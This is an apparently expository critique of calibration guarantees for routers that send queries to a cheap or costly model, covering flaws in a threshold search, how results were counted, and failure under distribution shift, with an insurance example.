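The published search for a threshold is flawed because it starts at the lowest threshold and moves up until one passes, which gives a useless gate many chances to pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and a useless gate has a true failure rate just above 20 percent at every threshold. With 300 calibration queries, the full set passes by luck about 8 percent of the time, and so does the set of the 11 highest-scoring queries. At least one of the two passes about 16 percent of the time, which is already more than the promised 10 percent, and the thresholds in between add further chances. Uddin, Khider and Bauer justify the search with a rule for testing hypotheses in a fixed order, but that rule requires stopping at the first failure. A valid version starts from a strict threshold, chosen in advance so that enough queries lie above it, and lowers it until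 the bound first exceeds the limit. Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter search of this kind.

The promise also counts as kept whenever the method does not use the cheap model. Uddin and colleagues tested 35 datasets of numerical data with six definitions of failure. They found a usable threshold for a 10 percent limit in 34 of the 210 combinations, and the true failure rate exceeded the limit in 7 of those 34. That is 3 percent of all combinations but 21 percent of those where the cheap model was used.

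Even a correct search assumes that the calibration queries and the later ones are exchangeable, as if they all came from one shuffled pile. Suppose 90 percent of the questions that the gate passes concern home insurance, where the cheap model fails 10 percent of the time, and 10 percent concern commercial policies, where it fails half of the time. The overall failure rate is 14 percent, under a limit of 20. If the insurer then takes on many business customers and commercial questions grow to 60 percent, the rate rises to 34 percent, although the gate and the models have not changed. The guarantee provides no way to detect this. Even before the change, it limited only the average failure rate, not the rate on commercial questions.

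*RACER* (2026) and *CopRoute* (2026), which calibrate routers that return a set of models instead of one, rely on the same assumption. If the insurer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the calibration labels to match the new mix can restore the guarantee, but estimating the weights adds error. An unannounced update to either model also breaks the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. The simplest protection is to keep labelling a small random sample of the questions that go to the cheap model, and to recalibrate when the failure rate starts to rise.
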